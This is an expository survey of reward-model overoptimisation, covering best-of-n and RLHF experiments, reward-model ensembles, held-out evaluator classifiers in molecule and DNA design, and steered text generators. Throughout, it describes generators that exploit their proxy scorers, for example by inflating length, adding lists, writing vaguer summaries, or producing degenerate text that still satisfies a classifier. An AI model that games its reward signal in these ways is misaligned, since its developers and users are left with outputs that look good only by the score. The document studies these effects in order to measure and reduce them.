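Tasks with checkable answers can be used to test for the rise and fall in performance without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. But in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), accuracy fell with larger n on some datasets and kept rising on others, where stopping early would have reduced accuracy.

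### The 2026 revision: how many labels support how much steering

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of proxy size simply, but not the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues filled this gap in September 2026. The upper bound described earlier implies that the best achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They tested whether real proxies follow that pattern.

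Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These differences make it less likely that the gold model and a proxy share the same quirks. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels. The choice makes little practical difference, because under either formula each tenfold increase in labels adds about as much to the peak as the previous one, or slightly less.

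Repeating the test with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones, produced the same pattern with a slightly looser fit. This removes one of the main doubts about the original design.

Aouad and colleagues recommend stopping at a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates. Reusing another project's n or KL limit is therefore hard to justify unless both projects have similar amounts of labelled data.

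Their experiments covered less than reinforcement learning does in practice. Besides best-of-n, they tested a method that reweights 8,192 existing responses per prompt to imitate a trained generator. Reweighting can't produce text that the original generator never wrote, which is where the worst errors should occur according to the theory. They suggest testing human preferences and actual training next.

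### Accurate proxies that steer badly

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, and they found weak support for this. If it were true, a developer could choose a steering classifier by its test accuracy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate proxy can be a worse guide for training a generator. Their proxies were language models that compare two short stories and name the better one. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but when the proxies were used to train a story generator, the verdict-only ones led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of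 eight matched settings. An early version of one reasoning proxy, with 79.2% accuracy, was also a better guide than a later version from the same training run, with 82.3%.

The two kinds of proxy also differed in how they were trained, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model was a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, and it may have favoured the models most similar to it. When Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is too close to half to settle the question.

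The gold ratings also did not reflect repetition that any reader would notice. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories from the verdict-only run opened with the same line.

The experiment also complicates the earlier finding about generator size. Under the reasoning proxies, the largest generator peaked after about 130 training steps, a mid-sized one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run, at around 460. Larger generators may find a proxy's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. They measured training in steps rather than KL divergence, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

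### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Developers often collect new labels as the generator changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting training over a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs from the latest generator. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth with every method they tried, and for most methods the gains got smaller after the third. A logarithmic formula also predicts diminishing gains, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

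Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the generator from its original state each round was safest, because generators that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

### Ensembles of steering models

Another remedy is to steer with a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*. If one overrates a bad output, the others may not.

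Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same labels, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the proxies disagreed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

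With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty eliminated overoptimisation for up to 12,500 candidates, but the plain average still overoptimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

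These results made ensembles look close to a full solution that needed little extra compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported that one reward model with three separate output layers did about as well as three full models. But in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used a different gold model and different proxies, steering by the lowest score in an ensemble still led to overoptimisation.

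Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real labels. Their tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained copy with ensembles built from different copies.

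Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had separate bases. On Reddit summaries with best-of-n, outputs chosen by a single reward model beat the unsteered generator's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with a shared base reached 87.3%, and one with separate bases 90%. The larger reward model was trained on the same labels as the ensembles, so the researchers also used a prompted language model that was not trained on them. Its judgements also favoured ensembles but showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

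Even the best ensembles failed to prevent some habits that every member rewarded. About 8% of the assistant answers in the labelled data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble about half did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

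The two studies differ partly because they count different things as errors. If a gold model scores long answers higher, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct by definition. With human labels, the same preference can be an error that every proxy learns from the data. Gold-model experiments therefore probably overstate how well ensembles work.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J classifiers have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has the variance

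σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Adding classifiers shrinks the first term towards zero, but the total never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive. In the earlier film review example, where the true attribute had variance 1 and the classifier's error had variance 0.5, an ensemble changes the best of 16 as follows.

| Steering score | Average score of the winner | True value | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
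| Five, error correlation 0.5 | 2.01 | 1.55 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited number, error correlation 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Five, independent errors | 1.85 | 1.68 | 0.17 |

Five independent classifiers do much better than any number of half-correlated ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a trained generator's true reward approaches the best possible value as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows. If the models share a bias, the true reward instead approaches the value that the biased reward would produce.

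Afrin and Shihab also measured the effect on mathematics problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 candidate answers for each problem. Compared with a single model, the five together cut the overstatement by 0.107 on a standardised scale but raised the share of correct answers chosen by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average on correctness. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the results might differ with a stronger one.

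Drawing an ensemble's members from different model families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a generator was trained against the average verdict of four language models from different developers, its accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Watching for disagreement within the ensemble won't reveal such failures, because the level of agreement doesn't show how much error the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for ensembles of any size.

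## Experiments with a second classifier trained on separate data

Gao and colleagues could plot the true score because they used a model to define it. A developer whose labels come from people or laboratories can't do that, but can split the labelled data, train the steering classifier on one part and an evaluator on the other, and check whether their scores diverge as the steering gets stronger.

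### Three scores for every molecule

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from drug discovery, where the generator proposes molecules and the attribute is activity against a chosen protein. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, took three datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements. Each dataset concerns one protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2) and labels molecules as active or inactive. They split each one at random into halves with equal proportions of active molecules, then trained three classifiers:

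- The steering classifier learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximise its score.
- The *model control* learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the second half.

All three were random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data, and its score is the share of trees that predict "active". The seed determines the resamples and which chemical features each tree can use.

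If the steering score rises and the model control's score doesn't, the generator is benefiting from quirks of the steering forest, because both forests had the same training data. If the data control's score is lower still, the additional gap comes from peculiarities of the first half of the data, such as a chemical fragment that happened to occur in several of its active molecules. Neither comparison reveals an error that all three classifiers make.

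In the earlier film-review example, suppose 0.10 of the classifier's error variance of 0.5 comes from the seed, 0.15 from the training half, and 0.25 from errors common to all three classifiers. The best of 16 reviews has a steering score of 2.16 and a true value of 1.44. Its average score is then 2.02 from a model control and 1.80 from a data control, so the data control reveals half of the inflation.

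Renz and colleagues ran three generators: a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules, a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters and retrains on its best ones, and a search through a numerical encoding of molecules. As the steering score rose, both control scores lagged behind it and sometimes fell. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the steering classifier and its training data.

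### Disagreement before any steering

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced these results but disputed the conclusion, which assumes that the three classifiers agree about ordinary molecules. Nobody had checked that assumption. Two classifiers can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about which molecules rank highest.

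To check, the researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset before splitting the rest. Few of these molecules had high scores, so they expanded the set tenfold with close variants, made by swapping the chemical groups attached to a ring. No generator was used to produce them.

The steering classifier and the data control already scored these molecules differently. The average difference grew with the steering score and reached about 0.3 among the highest scorers on all three datasets. For EGFR, the best molecules had steering scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that maximised the steering score while producing only ordinary molecules should therefore get a data-control score of about 0.2, without exploiting anything. The difference between the steering classifier and the model control did not grow in this way, so the objection applies better to the data control's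 lag than to the model control's.

This effect comes from selecting on the score alone, and that explanation changes the diagnosis more than the practical problem. If Langevin et al. are right, the generator did nothing worse than a person who picks the top-scoring molecules from a catalogue, but that person would also be wrong to take the steering score at face value.

It's also unclear which of the two classifiers was more accurate. The halves are interchangeable, so the steering classifier would probably score the molecules at the top of the data control's ranking just as poorly. Laboratory labels could in principle show which classifier was closer to the truth, but a tenth of the EGFR dataset contains only about four active molecules, and the variants have no labels.

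### The tolerance-interval test

Some disagreement beforehand doesn't show that it accounts for the whole gap. Langevin and colleagues therefore worked out what the control scores should look like if the generator produced ordinary molecules:

1. Divide the range of steering scores into 25 equal bins. For each bin, record the data-control scores of the set-aside molecules that fall into it.
2. Stop at some round of generation and note the steering score of every molecule produced.
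3. For each of those scores, draw ten data-control scores at random from the matching bin.
4. Pool the draws and find the interval that contains 95% of them.
5. Compare the interval with the data-control scores that the generated molecules actually received. If these lie below it, ordinary disagreement is not enough to explain the gap.

On all three datasets, the control scores stayed above the lower end of the interval throughout. The test gave the same result with the model control. Langevin and his co-authors also looked at the 5% of set-aside molecules with the highest steering scores. For EGFR and DRD2, these were much more similar to the first half of the data than to the second, so that resemblance can also arise without a generator.

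The test is easy to pass, though, because the interval, as Langevin and his co-authors describe it, covers the spread of individual molecules, while the curves they compare with it are averages. If the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.45 and the expected average were 0.2, a generator whose molecules averaged 0.1 would pass, even though ordinary molecules with the same steering scores would average twice that.

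The datasets are also small, with 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). The highest score bins therefore depend on a handful of molecules and their variants, so the expected range there is poorly known. For EGFR, no set-aside molecule scored above 0.6, so there is no comparison for generated molecules that scored above that level.

Langevin and his co-authors concede that the generators may still have exploited biases. In their discussion, they then attribute the gap to the original disagreement instead of exploitation, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

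### Two tasks where the classifiers agreed beforehand

The second experiment is better evidence. If the classifiers' disagreement beforehand causes the gap, the gap should disappear when they agree, so the experiment used two purpose-built tasks on which they mostly agreed.

The first task concerned the enzyme ALDH1. They matched structurally similar molecules into 18 active and 46 inactive pairs and split each pair between the two halves. The second task used the old JAK2 data with steadier forests, which had 200 trees instead of 100. Each leaf (an endpoint of a tree) had to contain at least three training molecules instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule.

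The gap between steering and control scores almost vanished when the same three generators were run on these tasks. Strong steering therefore doesn't always make two classifiers' scores diverge, which is evidence against the original interpretation.

However, the starting population was different too. Renz and his co-authors started the generators from a random sample of ChEMBL, while Langevin and his co-authors started them from the set-aside molecules, arguing that a generator should begin with the kind of molecules its classifier was trained on. This is sensible advice, but it also gives the generator less opportunity to reach regions where the classifier is unreliable. If exploitation happens mainly in those regions, the new starting point would suppress it. Making one change at a time would show which one closed the gap.

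Pairing similar molecules across the two halves of the ALDH1 data also makes both classifiers likely to learn the same mistakes. If they do, the data control will give high scores to molecules that exploit those mistakes. The JAK2 task is more convincing because its classifiers were made to agree without matching their training data.

Agreement did not guarantee sensible molecules in either task. The neural network still produced structures that chemists would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. Langevin and his co-authors reasonably treat this as a separate problem, since the classifiers predict activity and not whether a molecule is stable or possible to make. But this also means that agreement among the three scores is weak evidence that a molecule would be useful as a drug.

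### A second predictor has its own errors

Langevin and his co-authors blame the classifiers more than the generators, and there is independent evidence that such classifiers are weak. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) used a dataset with the right answer for each of the 65,536 possible eight-letter DNA sequences. A predictor trained on 1% of them made larger errors on the other 99%.

A data control trained on equally few examples has the same weakness. Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, work out what this means for the design. Let J(G, f) be the average score that a predictor f gives to the molecules from a generator G, and J\*(G) their true average. Let f∞ be the predictor that the same training procedure would produce from unlimited data. On average over possible datasets, the inflation then has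 two parts:

J(G, f) − J\*(G) = [J(G, f) − J(G, f∞)] + [J(G, f∞) − J\*(G)]

The first bracketed term arises because the data are limited and the same data are used both to steer the generator and to evaluate it. This term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of labelled molecules. The second bracketed term arises because the predictor has the wrong form, like the straight line in the example from Bastani and colleagues, and it can remain no matter how large N becomes.

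A data control is meant to measure the first bracket. Kajino and his co-authors prove that the error in its estimate shrinks only as 1/N, as the bracket itself does, so the error can be as large as the quantity being measured. This is because the test set has to train a new predictor, and a predictor trained on few examples can be biased. In ordinary machine learning, a test set is used only to compute an average, which is right in expectation even for a small set.

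The second classifier's errors could make the measured inflation too large as well as too small. Half of the EGFR data contains about 20 active molecules. A forest trained on those will probably give low scores to active molecules that don't resemble them, and the drop from the steering score to the forest's score then overstates the inflation. The drop is a minimum estimate only when the evaluator is right on average for both strong and weak outputs.

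Kajino and colleagues recommend a method called the *bootstrap*, which holds no data back. The developer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and trains a predictor and a generator on it. Both the new predictor and the original one then score the new generator's molecules. The difference between their average scores approximates the first bracket, with the original data used in place of the real world. Kajino and colleagues averaged this difference over 20 such datasets and subtracted the result from the steering score. The remaining error shrinks as 1/N², but the method requires training 20 extra generators.

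They tested it using a predictor of activity against the protein CCR5 as the simulated truth. With 128 training molecules, the second bracket was about twice as large as the first, so most of the inflation was of a kind that neither a data control nor the bootstrap is designed to measure. The bootstrap underestimated the first bracket but still improved the reported score. Keeping the generator close to the training data reduced the second bracket but also made the molecules worse.

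### Train and test preference models at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the split to language models at Anthropic. They trained *preference models* (PMs), their name for reward models, on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. For this experiment, they trained a *train PM* on half of the comparisons and a *test PM* on the other half. They then used reinforcement learning to steer an assistant towards replies that the train PM scored highly, and scored those replies with the test PM.

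Bai and his co-authors repeated this with assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, they trained all seven against the largest train preference model (PM), and in the other, they trained each against a train PM of its own size. Test PMs of seven sizes then scored every assistant. Preference scores are only meaningful relative to one another, so they subtracted each PM's average score on a common set of several thousand samples.

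The scores from the train and test preference models (PMs) agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the test PM gave lower scores. Larger PMs were more robust, and assistants trained with small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest test PM.

Langevin's objection is weaker here because the gap was not there at the start of training. If the two models simply had a fixed amount of independent error, the gap would have grown in proportion to the score from the beginning. The objection still has some force, though, because Bai and his co-authors also found that preference models were less accurate at comparing two replies when both had high scores. The train and test PMs might therefore disagree about ordinary high-scoring replies too. Settling this would require a comparison like the tolerance-interval test, using ordinary replies whose train scores are as high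 as the steered assistant's.

Bai and colleagues call the experiments "not conclusive" because the two models may fail in the same way. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and had the same kinds of earlier training. For example, in a test dialogue written by people, Anthropic's preference models strongly preferred a reply that reported the results of a Google search with subtle inaccuracies over a better reply that admitted to not knowing the answer. Training on more choices by the same crowdworkers would probably not correct this error.

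The assistants in this experiment could also use only 32 tokens per reply, or about two dozen words. That leaves little room for the growth in length that Eisenstein and colleagues saw, so the gap might be different with longer replies.

### What holding data back costs

Splitting the data between two classifiers weakens the one used for steering. The loss is small for a large dataset. A formula that Bai and his co-authors fitted to their helpfulness data implies that halving the number of comparisons lowers a preference model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. For a small dataset, the loss can be prohibitive, as Langevin and his co-authors point out. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, so a project with 3,000 could be left without a usable steering classifier if it split them.

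Using the control score to make decisions has a second drawback. Renz and his co-authors suggested stopping generation when the control scores stop rising. The control classifier then helps to choose the final outputs, so it is no longer a fully independent evaluator. A fully independent final score would require a third portion of the data.

Some researchers save data by training the evaluator on the full dataset. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) did this for protein design, with an evaluator whose training data included all of the steering predictor's. When the generator was steered without a KL penalty, the evaluator predicted that all of its proteins were more stable than the natural version, but a separate program that predicts protein shapes predicted that only 34% would fold into the intended shape. With a KL penalty, 86% were predicted to be more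 stable and 92% to fold into the intended shape.

### Split data in DNA design

The same paper used a proper split for DNA, where data are plentiful. The task was to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The dataset contains about 700,000 sequences of 200 letters, each with a laboratory measurement of activity in human cells. The researchers trained one predictor for steering on half of the chromosomes and another for evaluation on the other half. Each predictor's scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the measurements on the half it was not trained on. The two should therefore have agreed fairly well before any steering, at least on average.

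A second check used a classifier trained on a different kind of measurement to predict whether DNA is accessible to proteins in the cell, as active enhancers should be. A third check compared how often each three-letter combination occurs in the designed sequences and in the most active natural ones.

| Generator | Median score from the held-out predictor | Predicted accessible | Correlation with natural sequences |
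|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| Classifier guidance during generation | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.07 |
| Trained on the steering score, with KL penalty | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Trained on the steering score, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |

The generator without a KL penalty scored highest on the held-out predictor, although the paper regards it as over-optimised. The paper attributes this to the many similar regions on different chromosomes, which meant that the two halves of the data were not very different. Both predictors also started from the same pretrained model, Enformer. Sequences generated with classifier guidance scored much higher on the held-out predictor than those from the unsteered generator, but none passed the accessibility classifier.

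The accessibility classifier is also an imperfect check. With another training setting, 95.9% of the sequences passed it, but their correlation with natural sequences was only 0.57.

This split has since become a convention. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) and *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) all steer with one Enformer-based predictor of enhancer activity and evaluate with another trained on separate data. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* uses the split to avoid data leakage and adds the accessibility classifier to detect over-optimisation. The extra classifier seems necessary, given how the held-out predictor ranked the generators in the table.

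Other recent work uses evaluators that differ in more than their training data. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) optimised molecules against AutoDock Vina, a program that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. It then rescored the top 50 from each method with GNINA, a separately trained neural network. The new method beat an existing one on both scores, and the paper presents this as evidence that it wasn't exploiting Vina. But the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.3 for each method's molecules. Langevin's question applies here too, because a low correlation among top-scoring molecules could come from the optimisation, from disagreement between the scores that existed before it, or from the narrow range of scores among those molecules.

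Shor and Venugopalan (2026), in *AutoNovo*, measured beforehand how well three predictors of DNA accessibility agreed. The predictors, BPNet, ChromBPNet and Enformer, differ in architecture and partly in the type of measurement they learned from. Their scores on 100 starting sequences had correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. Shor and Venugopalan describe an outside predictor as "akin to a one-way test", since disagreement often exposes an artefact but agreement doesn't prove that a sequence will work.

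An AI system wrote programs that edit DNA sequences to improve a predictor's score. Some of these programs beat four existing methods in every pairing of a steering predictor with a different evaluator. This is encouraging, although the best of sixteen programs will look somewhat better than it is on any score used to select it.

The program with the best BPNet score is a clearer test, because it was guided by BPNet and developed without ChromBPNet. Lower scores are better in this study. The program's sequences scored −61.2 on BPNet, compared with −40.9 for the best existing method. They also scored at least as well as the existing methods' sequences on Enformer, which had been used to help select the program's code. On ChromBPNet, however, they scored −9.1, worse than the sequences from all four existing methods, which scored between −10.0 and −10.5.

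## Text generators scored by their own classifier and by an outside one

Text researchers rarely need to split a dataset to get a second evaluator, because many trained sentiment and toxicity classifiers are free to download. Mireshghallah and colleagues steered *Mix and Match* with one classifier, scored its output with another as well, and published both scores, so readers can see how much of the reported success also appears under the second classifier.

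### Paired scores in Mix and Match

Both sentiment classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews. For each of 14 short openings, such as "The lake" and "The chicken", Mix and Match generated 20 texts meant to be positive and 20 meant to be negative. PPLM, which adjusts GPT-2's hidden states, did the same task without using Mix and Match's classifier. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled with the intended sentiment.

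| Length | Generator | Mix and Match's classifier | Outside classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | Mix and Match | 94.3 | 65.1 | 29.2 |
| 12 tokens | PPLM | 71.7 | 58.0 | 13.7 |
| 20 tokens | Mix and Match | 96.3 | 65.9 | 30.4 |
| 20 tokens | PPLM | 74.5 | 57.6 | 16.9 |
| 50 tokens | Mix and Match | 93.8 | 68.6 | 25.2 |
| 50 tokens | PPLM | 73.6 | 60.7 | 12.9 |

Mix and Match loses 25 to 30 points under the outside classifier. Some of that loss will be ordinary disagreement, of the kind that Langevin and colleagues found before any steering. PPLM gives a rough estimate of it, since its score also falls by 13 to 17 points. Subtracting PPLM's gap from Mix and Match's leaves an excess gap:

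12 tokens: 29.2 − 13.7 = 15.5 points

20 tokens: 30.4 − 16.9 = 13.5 points

50 tokens: 25.2 − 12.9 = 12.3 points

Mix and Match leads PPLM by 20 to 23 points when scored by its own classifier, but by only 7 to 8 points when scored by an outside one. It still looks like the better method, though its lead is more than 60% smaller on the outside classifier.

The subtraction assumes that ordinary disagreement between the classifiers lowers every score by the same number of points, which is doubtful. Half the targets were positive and half negative, so uncontrolled text should score about 50% on either classifier. Measured from 50%, the two methods lose about the same proportion of their gain when the outside classifier scores them. Mix and Match keeps 34% of its gain at 12 tokens, 34% at 20 and 42% at 50, while PPLM keeps 37%, 31% and 45%.

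This could happen, for example, if the outside classifier found the intended sentiment in 67% of the texts that pass Mix and Match's classifier and in 33% of those that fail it, whichever method wrote them. Its scores at 12 tokens would then be 65.1% for Mix and Match and 57.4% for PPLM, almost exactly the published ones. Langevin's objection to the molecule experiments applies here too. If the two classifiers already disagree, a generator with a higher steering score can lose more points when the outside classifier scores its texts.

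Choosing between the two readings requires both classifiers' labels for each text, which the averages don't provide. Many of these texts are nothing like reviews, so two classifiers trained on Yelp reviews might agree on as few as 67% of them, which would otherwise be surprising. One of the paper's positive examples is "the country is noted for attracting a quarter-million tourists", and two good classifiers could easily label it differently. The excess gap of 12 to 16 points therefore depends on an assumption, but the outside classifier's results don't support a figure close to 94% with or without it.

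The annotators in this comparison judged only fluency, though human ratings could also have settled how positive the texts were. They preferred Mix and Match in 71% of pairs at 12 tokens and 47% at 50 tokens.

### Rewriting sentences instead of continuing them

The gap was smaller when the task was to reverse the sentiment of existing Yelp sentences. This experiment also has a better baseline, because Mireshghallah and colleagues ran both classifiers on human-written rewrites.

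| Rewrites by | Mix and Match's classifier | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.7 | 85.6 |
| Two older systems | 84.9 and 84.9 | 79.8 and 80.2 |
| Mix and Match, more weight on keeping the original words | 94.7 | 82.9 |
| Mix and Match, more weight on the classifier | 97.5 | 90.0 |

On the human rewrites, the two classifiers give nearly the same average, so neither is generally stricter on this kind of text. The gaps of 12 and 7.5 points for Mix and Match are harder to attribute to ordinary disagreement between classifiers than the gaps in the first experiment. The older systems, which didn't use the classifier, have gaps of about 5 points.

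Giving the steering classifier more weight raised its own score by only 2.8 points and the outside classifier's score by 7.1, which narrowed the gap between them. The steering score had little room to rise because it was already near 100%, so the gap between the two percentages is a poor guide to inflation near the top of the scale. The outside classifier also rated the last version above the human rewrites, but this may only mean that people express sentiment in ways that both classifiers sometimes miss.

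Mireshghallah and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the term that keeps the text fluent, steering by the classifier alone gave 99.0% on the steering classifier and 84.5% on the outside one. With the fluency term restored, the scores were 99.2% and 96.5%. The term cut the gap from 14.5 points to 2.7 without lowering the steering score. This would be expected if much of the inflation came from text unlike anything in the steering classifier's training data.

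The text from the classifier-only version was very strange. Its median perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, was 3,825, compared with 170 for the human rewrites. The outside classifier still found the intended sentiment in 84.5% of it. (Neither of these two versions had any term for preserving the original sentence, and both changed at least seven words on average.)

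In a third task, changing the formality of sentences, the outside classifier was unreliable. It labelled 100% of the human-written informal rewrites as informal, but only 9.4% of the formal ones as formal. Mix and Match scored 91.2% on its own classifier. On the outside one, it scored 96.7% for informal rewrites and 23.1% for formal ones. The 23.1% is more than twice the human score, but without that comparison it would look like proof that the 91.2% was severely inflated.

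### Swapping the steering score

Another task in the same paper comes closest to a controlled experiment on circularity, because the researchers kept the generator fixed and changed only the score that steered it. The score measured a character's agency, or how far the character acts instead of merely wishing. Raising a sentence's agency might mean replacing "wished for" with "pursued". The researchers could score agency with a trained classifier or with a published list of verbs sorted by agency.

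| Version of the 549 test sentences | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Steered by the classifier | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| Steered by the word list | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| Steered by both | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| PowerTransformer | 64.8 | 69.2 |

Each version outscores the other on the measure used to steer it. Steering by the classifier also raised the word-list score by 59 points, while steering by the word list raised the classifier's score by only 16.

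PowerTransformer is an older system that learned the task by paraphrasing. It ties with the classifier-steered version on the word list, even though the steered version scores 32 points higher on the classifier.

The word list has not been shown to measure agency accurately. It counts verbs, so it presumably treats "she did not pursue it" as high agency, and nobody asked people how much agency the rewritten characters had. When both scores steer the generator, both come out near 90%, but no independent evaluator is left. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that their method beats PowerTransformer on the word list because its sampling is "directly built on the metrics we care about", which accurately explains the high score but is also the reason to discount it.

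### A satisfied classifier and text at chance level

In Mix and Match, the steering classifier at least reads the text. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied a design in which it reads only a list of numbers that the generator later turns into text. The design is a *concept bottleneck*, and it works as follows:

1. An encoder converts a review into a code, with 32 numbers for each of four attributes: sentiment, the gender label in the dataset, type of cuisine, and tense.
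2. A small classifier, called a head, reads each block of 32 numbers and predicts its attribute.
3. An injector uses the code to adjust the hidden states of a language model, which learns to reproduce the review.

During training, every code comes from a real review. To write a new review with chosen attributes, the developer needs a code without having a review to encode. The obvious approach, *classifier inversion*, is to search for a code that makes the heads predict the chosen labels:

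z\* = argmin Σₐ CE(Wₐzₐ, cₐ)

Here zₐ is the block of the code for attribute a, Wₐ the weights of its head, and cₐ the target label. CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the head assigns the target a higher probability. The formula has no term that keeps the code close to the codes of real reviews. Once a head predicts the right label, doubling every number in the block raises that label's probability further, so the search can always lower the loss by scaling the block up.

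The search satisfied the heads. Bing and Shao then graded the resulting text with the separate classifiers of a public benchmark. Three of the attributes have two possible values and cuisine has five, so guessing gives an average accuracy of (50 + 50 + 50 + 20) / 4 = 42.5%. The text scored 43.0% with a small GPT-2, 41.5% with LLaMA-3.2 1B, and 45.3% and 46.9% with two other language models.

The generators themselves could be controlled. Bing and Shao also trained a small network that takes a set of labels and predicts the average code of the training reviews with those labels. With those codes, the same GPT-2 scored 67.7% and the same LLaMA scored 81.7% on attribute combinations seen in training.

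To find out where the inverted codes lay, the researchers recorded the mean and standard deviation of each dimension across the codes of 4,000 real reviews. The first distance in the table is roughly how many standard deviations a code lies from the mean in a typical dimension. The second is the average distance from a code to its ten nearest training codes.

| Source of the code | GPT-2: from the mean | GPT-2: to nearest codes | LLaMA: from the mean | LLaMA: to nearest codes |
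|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 3.34 | 17.6 | 3.74 | 10.2 |
| One real review | 1.00 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Predicted average | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

The injector had never received such extreme codes, and its adjustments became too large. The adjustment was 3.3 times as large as the hidden state in LLaMA's first layer and 85 times as large in the last. Some of the text repeated a single word, and some was grammatical but had nothing to do with restaurants.

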